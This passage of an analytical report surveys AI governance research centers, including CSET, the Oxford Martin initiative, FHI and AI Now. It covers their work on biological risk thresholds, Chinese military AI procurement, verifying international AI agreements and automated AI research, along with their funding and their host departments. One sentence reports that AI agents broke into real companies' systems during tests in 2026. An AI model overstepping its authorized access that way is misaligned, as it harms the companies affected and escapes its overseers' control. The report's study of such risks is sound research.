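| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers simple biology questions | No extra restrictions |
| None found, but real uncertainty | An assistant that digests scientific literature but has no new insights | Careful monitoring, perhaps for a year, and limits on sharing the model |
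| Severe risks, but some safe uses | An assistant that helps design vaccines but could also predict pathogens that escape them | Identity checks on users, limits on retraining, bans on some uses |
| Severe risks that safeguards cannot reliably contain | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture | No release; perhaps delete the model |

The second example no longer applies to the leading models, which now produce original research. The harder problem is deciding how much risk to accept. Suppose releasing a model carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a pandemic that kills a million people. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths, which few benefits could justify. If the chance is 1 in a million, the expected toll is one death, and the model's medical benefits might easily outweigh it. Experts could disagree by that much, and they have no record of past cases to settle the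 matter, whereas aviation engineers can compare their estimates with decades of crashes.

Still, the chain makes disagreements easier to locate. For example, a critic can accept that a model knows a lot of biology but deny that a lack of knowledge is what stops terrorists. The chain's biggest weakness is that it begins with a list of threats, so a danger that nobody thinks of gets no threshold or test.

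### National-security analysis at CSET

CSET appears alongside FHI in lists of catastrophic-risk organizations partly because of its funding, though extinction is not its main subject. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* files the grant that launched CSET under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI." CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists, among others, teams that study Chinese technology and the American technical workforce. Its researchers are more likely to study what the Chinese army is buying, and from whom, than whether military competition over AI could end in catastrophe, which a researcher at FHI might have asked.

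In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) asked whether China's army gets its AI only from the state-owned companies that have long supplied it. They collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the army published in 2023 and 2024. They used keyword searches and language models to find and read the notices, and checked a sample by hand. They looked up the 338 organizations that had won at least two contracts.

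Nearly three quarters of these were companies that do not report any state ownership, most of them founded after 2010. Together they won 764 contracts, more than the state-owned companies or the research institutions. But 11 of the 15 biggest winners were older suppliers, either state-owned companies or research institutions with defense ties. The vast majority of the newer companies and the research institutions were not under US sanctions, so sanctions on the well-known defense companies would miss them.

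The data is better than what researchers who study loss of control usually have, but it covers only what the army chose to publish. Contracts with a stated value total $535.5 million, a tiny part of Chinese military spending. Some companies that report no state ownership almost certainly have hidden ties to the state. The number of contracts between May and December rose 20%, from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024, although the report gives the increase as 16%.

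CSET's work reached officials quickly. CSET says that *The Wall Street Journal* ran an exclusive story on the report, that the chairman of the House committee on China spoke at a conference based partly on it, and that it informed congressional oversight of chip exports. A follow-up in 2026 examined what China's army wants to buy. According to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, one conclusion was that too much automation could cause a conflict to escalate, a concern closer to catastrophic risk.

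Readers can easily take evidence of Chinese progress as a reason for the United States to develop AI faster, which many researchers of existential risk would consider dangerous. CSET does not simply endorse a race, though. *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, a September 2026 report by Andrew Lohn listed on CSET's *CyberAI* page, argues that winning the race would not guarantee any economic, social or military benefit.

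### Checking whether countries keep an agreement

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative is closer to FHI in its concerns, but it works mostly on institutions. Trager studies international relations, and his co-director, Osborne, specializes in machine learning, according to the Oxford Martin School. The dated list in the initiative's *International AI Governance* begins in July 2023 with a paper on international institutions for advanced AI. By 2025 the initiative's researchers had taken up the more technical question of how countries that agreed to limit AI could verify each other's compliance.

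Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, reviewed the literature and consulted across cryptography, machine learning and international relations. They deliberately made the problem hard. They assumed that countries could spread training over many small data centers, that algorithms would improve fast, that militaries and spy agencies would use AI, and that a treaty might have to cover even those secret uses. This is how they rated several kinds of agreement:

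| Agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks, or AI chips | Yes, if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse | Same |
| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate AI work in data centers | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

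Data centers are the most important case because countries would be asking each other to reveal what they most want to hide. The proposed solution relies on *cryptographic commitments*, which are short strings that a computer calculates from files. A commitment does not reveal the file, but it won't match if the owner later produces a different file.

While a country trains or runs its models, trusted hardware in its data center generates commitments to the code and data. The country later sends the files to a neutral data center that both sides have built and inspected. Software there checks whether the files match the commitments and comply with the agreed rules. The other country learns only whether they comply.

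Some AI chips already have security features that could make the commitments. Designing new features and getting them into enough chips would take several years. Separate hardware in the network equipment might take only months to design, build and install, but nobody yet knows how difficult or expensive it would be at scale.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), an earlier report, is more cautious about the technology and relies more on people. It found that many ideal solutions were not yet feasible, but that physical inspections of data centers could often substitute for them. The two reports aren't fully independent, because Scher also worked on the Oxford one. Both depend on political will, and the Oxford report states that most AI computing will remain impossible to verify without it. This political assumption may be harder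 to satisfy than any of the report's technical assumptions, even though those are pessimistic.

Researchers and international bodies have since taken up the subject. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, calls verification foundational, although the Oxford initiative lists that report among its own publications. The UN's Scientific Advisory Board has produced a brief on verifying frontier AI, which CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI* summarizes. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examines what AI inspectors could borrow from nuclear inspectors. These publications show interest in verification, which is still some way short of governments adopting the Oxford scheme.

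### How agents changed the agenda

Much of the earlier work assumed that a person would ask a model for help with something dangerous. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, made researchers think more about what a model might do by itself. Agents also raised the possibility that AI would speed up its own development.

In July 2025 CSET held a closed workshop on this possibility, with participants from frontier AI companies, government, universities and civil society. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies were already using their newest models to build better ones, often before releasing them. The organizers describe two dangers, that people would understand less of the research and that they would have less time to react to its results. In the most extreme scenario, each improvement speeds up the next, and outsiders notice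 little until a company puts the resulting systems to use.

Participants agreed that this was possible and worth preparing for, but not that it was likely. Those with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress toward automation or an early plateau. More data may not resolve their disagreement, because they make different assumptions about how AI research works. If AI wrote nearly all of a company's code, one researcher could conclude that the rest of the work would soon be automated too, while another could reply that writing code was never the bottleneck. The organizers still want companies to disclose more, since almost all the evidence comes from what companies choose to release.

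In a July 2026 letter, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) assesses the letter's argument, including its claim that companies are close to automating the research completely. Saif Khan had also helped organize or draft CSET's workshop report. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a version of their recommendations published on Noahpinion, builds on CSET's findings to propose that companies disclose how much research they automate and any incidents that result. Pacing research by international agreement would also require some of the verification that the Oxford researchers studied.

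CSET's leaders have decided to expand its work on frontier AI, though China and military uses remain priorities. At Oxford, the Martin initiative has begun studying "agentic inequality," the gap in power between people who have capable agents and people who don't. In 2025, the ITU report described agent governance as "in its infancy," with only a handful of researchers. Those researchers now have actual cases to study from 2026, when agents broke into real companies' systems during tests.

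Carnegie Mellon University's center for Conceptual Research on Safe AI has responded differently to the arrival of capable systems. It does conceptual research to identify problems that today's systems do not yet show. By its account, early safety research either dealt with the machines of its time, such as self-driving cars, or reasoned about future ones from abstract ideas such as agents and the pursuit of power. Researchers can now run experiments on real models, which the center welcomes and wants theorists to learn from. But it worries that a field with so much to test will stop looking ahead.

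## How do funders sort the centers?

Most centers depend on outside money, so funders influence what the centers study. Funders can pay for a new center with a particular purpose, refuse to consider proposals on some topics, or choose researchers who already agree with them. Outsiders can easily miss this last kind of influence because the researchers can truthfully say that no funder told them what to conclude.

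### Gifts that set a purpose

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown $55 million over five years to launch CSET. Open Philanthropy gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, through their foundation, Good Ventures. The organization, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where money and work do the most good.

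In explaining the grant, Open Philanthropy's staff said they thought national security officials worried too much about technological superiority and too little about accidents or an unintended arms race. The staff expected more demands for government action on AI and wanted policymakers to have good advice. But heavy regulation seemed premature to them in 2019, and they worried that CSET might bring it on by drawing attention to AI. The funder's views have since shifted, and its recent call for AI governance proposals asked for government policies detailed enough for officials to carry out.

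The Minderoo Foundation, an Australian charity co-founded by the mining billionaire Andrew Forrest, funded work at several universities. It set up a Tech Impact Network of academics and gave them five years to tackle "lawlessness" in the technology industry, empower workers and reimagine technology, according to the University of Oxford's *Minderoo-Oxford Challenge Fund in AI Governance launched*. Oxford's challenge fund offered experimental grants to bring more disciplines into AI ethics. Julia Powles, who designed the network, said the network needed theater and poetry as well as scholars of labor and inequality. UCLA received $2.9 million to start an initiative on technology and power at its Center for Critical Internet Inquiry. In July 2026, CISL (2026) announced another £3 million from Minderoo over three years for the Cambridge center named after the foundation.

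A much smaller grant can also come with a specific purpose. In October 2017, a month before AI Now's launch, the Ford Foundation approved $250,000 for one position there to guide research on how AI affects civil rights, including those of marginalized groups.

| Funder and recipient | Amount | Period | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy to CSET | $55 million | Five years, awarded January 2019 | $11 million |
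| Open Philanthropy to CSET | $38.92 million | Three years, awarded August 2021 | About $13 million |
| Minderoo to UCLA | $2.9 million | Five years (assumed) | $580,000 |
| Minderoo to Cambridge | £3 million | Three years, announced July 2026 | £1 million |
| Ford to AI Now, then at NYU | $250,000 | January 2018 to August 2020 | About $94,000 |

The UCLA figure assumes the award was to last as long as the network. Over three years, the award would come to about $970,000 a year. Oxford's announcement gave no amount for the challenge fund.

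CSET's founding grant provided roughly five times as much per year as the UCLA, Cambridge and AI Now grants combined. The comparison is rough, since the grants come from different years and the centers had other income, but the difference is large enough to affect what kind of work a center can do. A center with $94,000 a year can pay one person, while one with $11 million a year can employ data scientists, translators and former officials long enough to build up a collection of Chinese military contracts. In January 2021, Open Philanthropy gave CSET a further $8 million, for a total of $101.9 million in less than three years.

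### Topics that a funder won't consider

Once a center exists, much of its money may come through open calls, whose rules determine which projects are worth proposing. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed on January 25, 2026, covered six areas, including technical governance, company policy, international governance, and law. Liability was among the possible legal topics. In every area, Coefficient Giving ruled out work without "likely major relevance to global catastrophic risks from AI." It was looking for effects on the scale of *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

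The rule can separate two projects that use nearly the same methods. Suppose one researcher wants to audit whether an AI company's tests would catch a model that helps people make biological weapons, and another whether a hiring program rejects older applicants. The call listed third-party audits of frontier companies as an example of fundable work, so the first researcher could have applied. The second would have had to argue that hiring software contributes to a global catastrophe.

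The second researcher might have a better chance of funding from Humanity AI, a group of ten American foundations that includes Ford, MacArthur, Mellon and the Omidyar Network. At its launch in October 2025, it promised $500 million over five years for five priorities, which the MacArthur Foundation lists as democracy, education, humanities and culture, labor and the economy, and security. The announcement mentions national security, but its examples under "security" are driverless cars and automated decisions about credit and lending. Humanity AI doesn't exclude work on extinction or loss of control, but there is little sign that its members want to fund it.

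Humanity AI's first round of pooled grants also sent little money directly to universities. Of the $18 million in the Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (May 12, 2026), $10 million was for a later open call. The longer list in the Ford Foundation's announcement of the same title covers the other $8 million. Ten organizations, including AI Now, received $500,000 each, and $3 million went to a public education program that the research institute Data & Society runs with a digital library group. The list names no university, although one grantee, the Center on Resilience & Digital Justice, may have a university host.

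Universities did slightly better with the $10 million that the MacArthur Foundation gave separately in support of Humanity AI. The London School of Economics received $2 million for a forum on AI and social science. The other seven recipients were think tanks, research institutes and nonprofits, including AI Now, which received $2 million to expand its work on national security.

Humanity AI (2026) opened the promised call on September 10 and closed it on October 21. By early December it had apparently not announced any winners. The call covers only three of the five priorities, leaving out democracy and security. *Open Call for Proposals* requires that the people most affected by AI set a project's goals and drive the work, and it excludes "research-only" projects. A center that works closely with unions, as Berkeley's Labor Center does, might be able to contribute to such a project, but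 a three-year study of workplace monitoring that led only to a book would not qualify. Grants range from $75,000 to $1 million for up to three years.

Two days after that deadline, the Astralis Foundation closed another call of about $10 million, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*. It sought proposals on how countries other than the United States and China could help make the AI transition safe, for instance by evaluating models or by acting as neutral parties when rivals check each other's compliance. It invited researchers first, then writers, builders and conveners, and most grants were to be between $100,000 and $2 million. An academic with no community partner had a chance in this call but not in the earlier one.

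Coefficient Giving's governance call also suited universities. The funder preferred projects at established research institutions, usually started with grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year, and valued a record of good research. Funders may therefore be sorting the field by type of institution as well as by topic, giving money for catastrophic risk to research institutions and money for present harms to groups that organize and campaign. That would help explain why so much present-harms work happens outside universities. It would not explain everything, because GovAI left Oxford even though it had funders who cared about its subject.

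The sorting by topic isn't complete either. In the summer of 2026, Coefficient Giving offered $10 million to $30 million for work on health and economic outcomes in a world that transformative AI might reshape, according to fundsforNGOs' *RFPs* (2026). Single grants could reach $10 million. A labor economist might therefore have found more money in that call than in Humanity AI's, if willing to study the future economy rather than current complaints from workers such as bus drivers.

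This makes joint projects harder to fund. A team designing one set of audit rules for both hiring software and frontier models would meet only part of each funder's criteria. It could apply to both funders and describe half the project to each, but it would then have to report to two funders that define success differently.

### Choosing people who already agree

CSET is the clearest case of a funder choosing people because of their views. Its first director, Jason Matheny, had run the US intelligence agencies' research organization. Open Philanthropy's staff checked his reputation with people in defense and intelligence. They also wrote that he was unusually attentive to the risks of new technologies and broadly shared their interest in cost-effective ways of doing as much good as possible, which is close to a definition of effective altruism. They thought nobody else combined these qualities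 with government experience to the same degree. Helen Toner, also on the founding team, had worked at Open Philanthropy and then studied Chinese AI in Beijing as a research affiliate of GovAI.

The funder also warned that it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left. He left in 2021 for a post at the White House, and that August Open Philanthropy gave CSET the $38.92 million. It may have trusted his successors as much, or CSET may by then have earned support on its record. Either way, the funding stopped depending on one like-minded person sooner than the funder had expected.

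Minderoo chose similarly. UCLA describes its network as scholars committed to challenging the unjust impact of digital technologies, so a researcher who wanted to find out whether the impact was unjust would have fit poorly. Humanity AI's founders picked their first grantees before opening a call to everyone else, and three of the eight organizations in MacArthur's separate round were also in the pooled one: AI Now, Data & Society, and the Pulitzer Center, which supports journalists. Funders often return to organizations that have used money well, which is reasonable, but it makes it harder for someone with an unfamiliar view to get started.

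In its governance call, Coefficient Giving welcomed applicants from across the political spectrum and said it expected many strong ones to hold views very different from those of its staff, who also disagree with one another. It advised applicants that familiarity with the outlook behind its AI grants would probably improve their chances, though someone can know that outlook well and still reject it. Applicants also had to present a plausible strategy for reducing catastrophic risk, so the call was open to people who disagree about how large the risk is or how to reduce it, but much less so to people who think the whole subject is a distraction.

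Open calls at least let people the funder doesn't know apply. In October 2024, Coefficient Giving raised its bar for this open call because it had received so many applications. Since closing the call, its staff have spent more of their time looking for important gaps themselves. It expects to give more to AI governance overall. If more of that money goes to projects its staff seek out, their judgment of people will matter more than any published rule.

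### Two programs at the National Science Foundation

Private funders have also put money into programs of the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency that funds much of the country's basic research. Amazon co-funded a program on fairness, and Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures co-funded one on safety. The two are useful to compare because the NSF ran both and used its usual expert review.

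| | Fairness in AI | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems |
|---|---|---|
| Private partner | Amazon | Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures |
| Date of call | 2021 (revising earlier calls) | 2023 |
| Expected funding | $7.6 million | $20 million over two years |
| Expected awards | 10 to 12, of $600,000 to $1 million each | About 18, of up to $1.5 million each |
| Lead researcher | Had to bring computer science expertise | No such rule |
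| What the partner could see | Summary numbers about the applications | The review process, proposals and unsigned reviews |

In the fairness program, NSF did not allow Amazon, the corporate partner, to observe the reviews or receive proposals. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) allowed the philanthropic partners, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, to do both. NSF made the award decisions in the safety program, and the partners' employees could not take part in any proposal. Still, a funder that can read every proposal in a small field learns who is working on what, which helps it decide whom to support on its own.

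Amazon had drawn criticism anyway. In 2019, when the fairness program was new, the Harvard law professor Yochai Benkler wrote in *Nature* that technology companies were trying to shape the debate over AI ethics. He also cited Facebook's funding of an AI ethics center at the Technical University of Munich, according to AIwire's *NSF Gets Pushback on AI Ethics Research*. Benkler wanted public funding for research on fair and beneficial AI, with peer review and openness to civil society. He thought governments should make companies share data with independent researchers and that companies should have only a small role in policy panels.

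NSF replied that Amazon had no role in choosing proposals. Amazon's researchers could advise a project only if the grant holder asked or agreed, and NSF expected the results, including publications, data and software, to be open to everyone. NSF also defended partnerships with industry in general, saying that they bring practical problems to university researchers.

The reply deals well with the fear that Amazon would favor its friends or suppress bad results, but less well with the fear that the company had already influenced the research question. In its 2021 call, NSF told researchers that the projects would "enable broadened acceptance of AI systems" and required computational innovation. Those terms could benefit Amazon even if it never read a proposal. Researchers could propose ways to make face recognition fairer, for example, but someone who thought the police should not use it at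 all, however accurate it became, would have had trouble fitting that view into a proposal.

NSF's safety program excluded projects that would make systems safer only by making them more accurate, as well as all research on defending systems against adversaries. The awards were less about catastrophe than a reader of Open Philanthropy's grants database might guess. In the first round, NSF gave $10.9 million to 11 projects, several of which concerned self-driving vehicles, robots or power systems. One, by UCLA and the University of Illinois, aimed to prevent bias and discrimination as well as unexpected failures. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million, a quarter of the program's planned budget, but left the choice of projects to NSF's reviewers and so ended up supporting fairly conventional engineering.

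AI Now takes no corporate money, which avoids the problem Benkler described and protects it from pressure by companies it criticizes. But it still needs money from foundations, and some of them owe their wealth to the same industry. The Omidyar Network's money comes from eBay, and the Packard Foundation's from Hewlett-Packard. A founder who has left a company has less reason to protect it than the company does, but that may not fully reassure researchers who worry about the power of technology billionaires.

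### How much does the money explain?

The dates count against the strong version of the argument about funders, that they create the division between the two orientations. FHI opened in 2005, years before Open Philanthropy existed, and UCLA's center was studying harm to vulnerable communities before it had Minderoo's support. Many researchers chose their subjects before they found funding.

Funders can still change a field without changing anyone's mind. Suppose there are 20 centers of equal size, ten focused on present harms and ten on catastrophic risk, and one funder triples the budgets of the ten whose focus it prefers. If staff numbers grow in proportion, three quarters of the field's researchers will work on that subject. Students will find more supervisors for it, journalists will find more experts to call, and it will look more important than it did before.

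CSET is the best evidence that money can also create a center, since it's hard to imagine Georgetown starting one that large without the gift. But CSET has written more about Chinese military technology and the American workforce than about human extinction, which one wouldn't predict from the funder's main interest. The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, which is outside effective altruism, has also given it grants. AI Now's case is also mixed, because MacArthur's $2 million was meant to help expand work on national security that the institute had already begun.

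A good test would compare centers that narrowly won a grant with similar centers that narrowly lost, and see whether their publications diverged. Such a study is difficult because most funders don't publish the names of rejected applicants. The existing evidence suggests that funders mostly determine how many people work on a subject and for how long, and have less effect on what those people believe.

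Totals for "existential-risk funding" need caution for similar reasons. The people who compile them rely heavily on funders' grant records, and therefore on funders' labels. Open Philanthropy files both the $5 million for NSF and its CSET grants under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI." Treating that label as meaning existential risk would add $106.9 million to the total from these four grants alone, including money for studies of Chinese procurement and tests for self-driving cars. Adding NSF's full $20 million as well would probably count the same $5 million twice.

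The totals on the other side are also a poor measure of how much money reaches university centers that study AI governance. Humanity AI's $500 million comes to $100 million a year, but this covers schools, museums and artists as well as AI policy. It also includes grants that the ten foundations make separately, some of which they might have made without the joint initiative. The pooled fund had announced a little over $18 million by May 2026.

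### Government money moves toward security

Governments decide what their own research institutes study, and in 2025 Britain dropped bias as a focus of its AI institute. On February 14, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Fortune (2025) quotes the government's statement that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech." In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) explained that the new name better reflected the institute's concern with serious risks that have security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

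It's debatable how much this changed. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the institute, said it had focused on security from the start, and Kyle also insisted that its work would stay the same. But Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization that studies AI and society, told reporters he was "deeply concerned," The Independent reported in *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. If Hogarth was right, the announcement moved little money, but anyone who studied bias could still infer from it that the country's best-known public AI institute was not going to be a partner.

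The AI Now Institute objected instead to the AI Security Institute's new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. It took the partnership as a sign that the government was turning toward the use of frontier AI in defense, and argued that such systems have security weaknesses of their own. A move toward security can mean protecting the public from dangerous AI or giving more AI to the armed forces, so it isn't automatically a victory for people who worry about catastrophe. Kyle's list also includes fraud and child abuse, which are present harms, but discrimination was dropped.

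The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that the government remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its main guide to managing AI risks. It also called for a research program on interpretability, ways of keeping AI systems under control, and *adversarial robustness*, which is how well a system withstands deliberate attempts to make it fail. In response, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which develops technology for the US military, created AI Forge with NSF. DARPA (2026) drew the program's research problems partly from a January workshop with eight leading AI companies and AI officials from the Department of War. It writes that a focus on security and reliability helps to "steer the broader AI community" toward capabilities needed for national security.

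Few funders are so open about trying to influence what other people study. AI Forge projects would receive $750,000 to $3 million for up to a year, according to Govly's *DARPA AI Forge Program* (2026). A fairness project in the program with Amazon could receive at most $1 million over three years, or about $333,000 a year, which is one-ninth of the annual budget of the largest AI Forge project. Defending AI systems against adversaries, which NSF excluded from its safety program in 2023, is now one of the three main subjects.

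AI Forge did not take its money directly from either of the earlier programs. The fairness call's deadline was in August 2021 and the safety call's last deadline was in January 2024, both before the change of administration. But the kind of project that university researchers can ask the government to support has changed. People who study catastrophic risk are familiar with interpretability and control, and many could apply without changing their research much. Scholars who study discrimination have no comparable opening in the program.

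The fit with catastrophic-risk research is imperfect, though. NSF's *AI Forge* presents the research as a way for companies and federal agencies to adopt AI faster, which is close to what NSF expected from fairness research when Amazon was its partner. Someone who wants better control of AI so that the government can use more of it will often choose the same experiments as someone who fears that AI is advancing too fast, but they may disagree about what to do if the experiments go badly. In AI Forge, a forum of companies, universities and government will choose and manage the projects, with a nonprofit to administer it. DARPA only asked universities for information in its June 2026 notice, so the notice does not show which will get money.

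## How do disciplines, host departments and venues sort the centers?

A funder can pay for a center, but a university still has to choose where to house it. The center's colleagues there have their own views about which questions are interesting and what makes a good answer, and so do the reviewers who accept or reject its papers.

### What counts as evidence

Suppose a city starts using an AI agent to decide benefit claims. A lawyer would want to know whose claims the agent has denied and whether they can appeal. A sociologist might sit in the benefits office and watch what the clerks do when they disagree with the agent's decisions. Someone in science studies, the field that examines how scientific and technical work gets done, might ask who persuaded the city that judging a claim is a prediction problem. All three need a real system to study. A philosopher or an economist can start before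 the city buys anything, with a model of what would happen if every city left such decisions to the same few agents. A security scholar might write a scenario in which a hostile state has tampered with the agent, and a machine learning researcher might build a test that gives it an incentive to break its instructions.

Academic training explains much of this division. American courts generally won't hear a case unless the plaintiff has suffered an injury or is about to, so lawyers learn to start from a client. Philosophers learn to argue from imaginary cases, and economists from simplified models. Security studies developed around the threat of a nuclear war that has never happened, so people in that field are used to planning for events without precedent. But these are only tendencies. Sociologists have studied nuclear accidents for decades, and international lawyers helped ban blinding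 laser weapons before armies had used them in battle.

People who rely on different evidence can still agree that a problem is urgent. In 2023, when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton warned of the dangers of advanced AI, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) urged readers to recognize when "sci-fi is dressed up as science" and to look at today's problems. When Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said that October that Britain would not rush to regulate a technology it did not yet understand, Mittelstadt replied that researchers had already done much to map AI's social and ethical risks. The following May, Oxford engineering professor Philip Torr and 24 other experts called in *Science* for action on the risks of advanced AI. Oxford University (2024) quotes Torr as wanting "concrete commitments." Mittelstadt relied on harms that researchers had documented and Torr's group partly on how fast AI might progress,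 but both wanted governments to act soon.

### Two studies of the research communities

The ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) has been a main venue for AI ethics research since 2018. *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) labeled 224 papers from the conference's first four years by topic and discipline. A paper could have several labels. Fairness was a topic of 69% of the papers, transparency and accountability of 26% each, and long-term impact of 17%. The most common subtopic of long-term impact was trust and disinformation, so the 17% is not a measure of work on catastrophic risk.

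Of such papers, 61% counted as science or engineering, 30% as humanities, social science or arts, and only 10% as law, whereas much of the work at Georgetown's privacy center and Berkeley's Labor Center comes from lawyers and social scientists. Many of the papers also didn't start from a documented case. Seventy-five used a ready-made dataset, most often one of three standard ones about people's incomes, criminal defendants and loan applicants, while only 23 used original data. Researchers who test a new fairness formula on widely used court records learn more about the formula than about any court.

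Discipline therefore explains less of the divide than it seems to, because computer scientists work on both sides. Some compare a model's errors across groups of people, and others look for dangerous abilities that nobody intended the model to have.

Legal, social science and ethics papers became more common at FAccT over the four years. So did work on accountability, though most of it proposed auditing tools or industry standards and offered little on regulation.

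The researchers also sent a questionnaire to 918 authors, reviewers and organizers, and 60 replied. Of the 54 who described their politics, two thirds called themselves liberal and none conservative or libertarian. That is too few replies to represent the whole community. But the five researchers, who all identify as liberal, progressive or left-wing, cite the lack of political variety at FAccT as one reason for doing the study.

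In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe AI safety as an *epistemic community*, a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They trace it through web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. They begin with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, decides to work on risks from AI, takes a job building language models, and reads safety papers on a forum after work. The student earns an ordinary degree but learns which problems matter from outside the department, which helps explain how two computer scientists with the same training can end up on different sides.

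According to Ahmed and colleagues, properly evaluating the community's claims about AI requires understanding how those claims have fused with its moral convictions. This warning is fair for forecasts, because a prediction that AI will soon surpass people also serves as career advice for young researchers. But people at FAccT share values and methods too, so sharing them can't by itself discredit a field's conclusions.

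Neither study compared the two communities, and each has a different bias. The FAccT researchers belong to the community they studied and mostly think well of it. Ahmed studied AI safety from outside. She trained in information studies, according to UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, and her article appeared in a special issue of *First Monday* on AI and power. Outsiders can notice habits that members take for granted, but they may also mistake something every academic field does for a peculiarity of this one.

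### Different departments on the same campus

Comparing centers at the same university rules out some explanations for their differences. The two Georgetown centers share a university president, a city and the Georgetown name, so none of these can explain why they study different things.

| University | Host of present-harms work | Host of catastrophic-risk work | What complicates the comparison |
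|---|---|---|---|
| Georgetown | Law school | School of foreign service | CSET studies military and economic competition more than extinction |
| Oxford | Internet Institute | Philosophy faculty until 2024; Oxford Martin School | The Martin School draws on many disciplines |
| Cambridge | Humanities and social-science research center until July 2026 | School of Arts and Humanities | The hosts are much alike |
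| Berkeley | Labor Center | Electrical engineering and computer sciences | One host studies work in general, the other builds technology |

At Georgetown, the centers' subjects closely match their host schools. The law school's center studies what the police may search and what legal standard they must meet. CSET is in a school that trains diplomats, where scientific and industrial competitiveness and the movement of talent and knowledge are ordinary subjects. Friedman reported in *Georgetown Announces AI-Focused Center* that CSET's first projects would cover both.

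Berkeley fits the pattern nearly as well. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where researchers study the dangers that come from how engineers specify an AI system's goals. Researchers at the Labor Center focus more on how employers use AI.

Discipline and host department don't separate the Cambridge centres neatly. Gina Neff, who took over the Minderoo centre in 2021, had the background one would expect. She is a sociologist who studies data and the future of work, and she came from the Oxford Internet Institute, according to the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Professor Gina Neff appointed to lead the Minderoo Centre* (2021). But CSER is also in the humanities, and its director from July 2023 was the historian Matthew Connelly, who studied catastrophic risk but worked from archives, as scholars of present harms often do. In the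 University of Cambridge's *Ensuring technology benefits humanity*, Connelly argues that the early history of nuclear weapons has lessons for AI but that too much of it is still secret. He was considering a project that would use machine learning to search declassified documents.

The overall pattern is real, but it doesn't prove that departments give centers their orientation. Founders choose hosts that suit them, and funders choose founders, as Open Philanthropy did with CSET. The Future of Life Institute's support also made Connelly's five-year post possible, according to its *University of Cambridge*, which describes a $1 million grant to CSER.

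People also take their subjects with them when they move. Neff worked on technology and labor before she came to Cambridge, and Toby Ord still studies large risks now that he is at the Oxford Martin School. Departments probably sort the field more by choosing whom to hire and keep than by changing researchers' minds. The clearest example is FHI, which could not hire freely for several years.

### How Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute

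FHI never fit comfortably in a philosophy faculty. Bostrom recruited mathematicians, computer scientists and economists as well as philosophers, did not make them teach, and put less and less pressure on them to publish in journals. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024) that the faculty valued peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world." The institute eventually outgrew the faculty, and most of its staff weren't philosophers.

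They also quarreled over administration. FHI's staff counted 308 emails to get one small grant into the institute's account, and called that amount of work "the Oxford." The university complained that FHI's staff used Gmail instead of Outlook and traveled without risk assessments. It also complained that the faculty had to pay the monthly charges for a SIM card that FHI had bought for a guest and failed to cancel. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had worked at FHI, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative."

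Several staff members told Ough that relations worsened in 2018, when Chris Timpson became the faculty's chair. Timpson declined to comment. A freeze on hiring and fundraising began in late 2020, and the Future of Humanity Institute says the faculty imposed it. Every former staff member Ough spoke to believed the freeze was meant to throttle their work.

The freeze and the paperwork affected research. Jan Kulveit had led a COVID-19 forecasting project during the first wave and wanted to extend it to the whole world. A philanthropic funder offered the money, but the university found it too difficult to accept a grant that would pay for outside software engineers. FHI asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy. Staff said this was poorly received.

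FHI had internal problems too. In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had designed its program for young researchers, resigned. In a letter to Bostrom that he shared with staff, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but said Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university. The letter reached the faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt, and Bostrom said it set FHI back by about a year. By June 2022 the staff had shrunk to its 2017 size.

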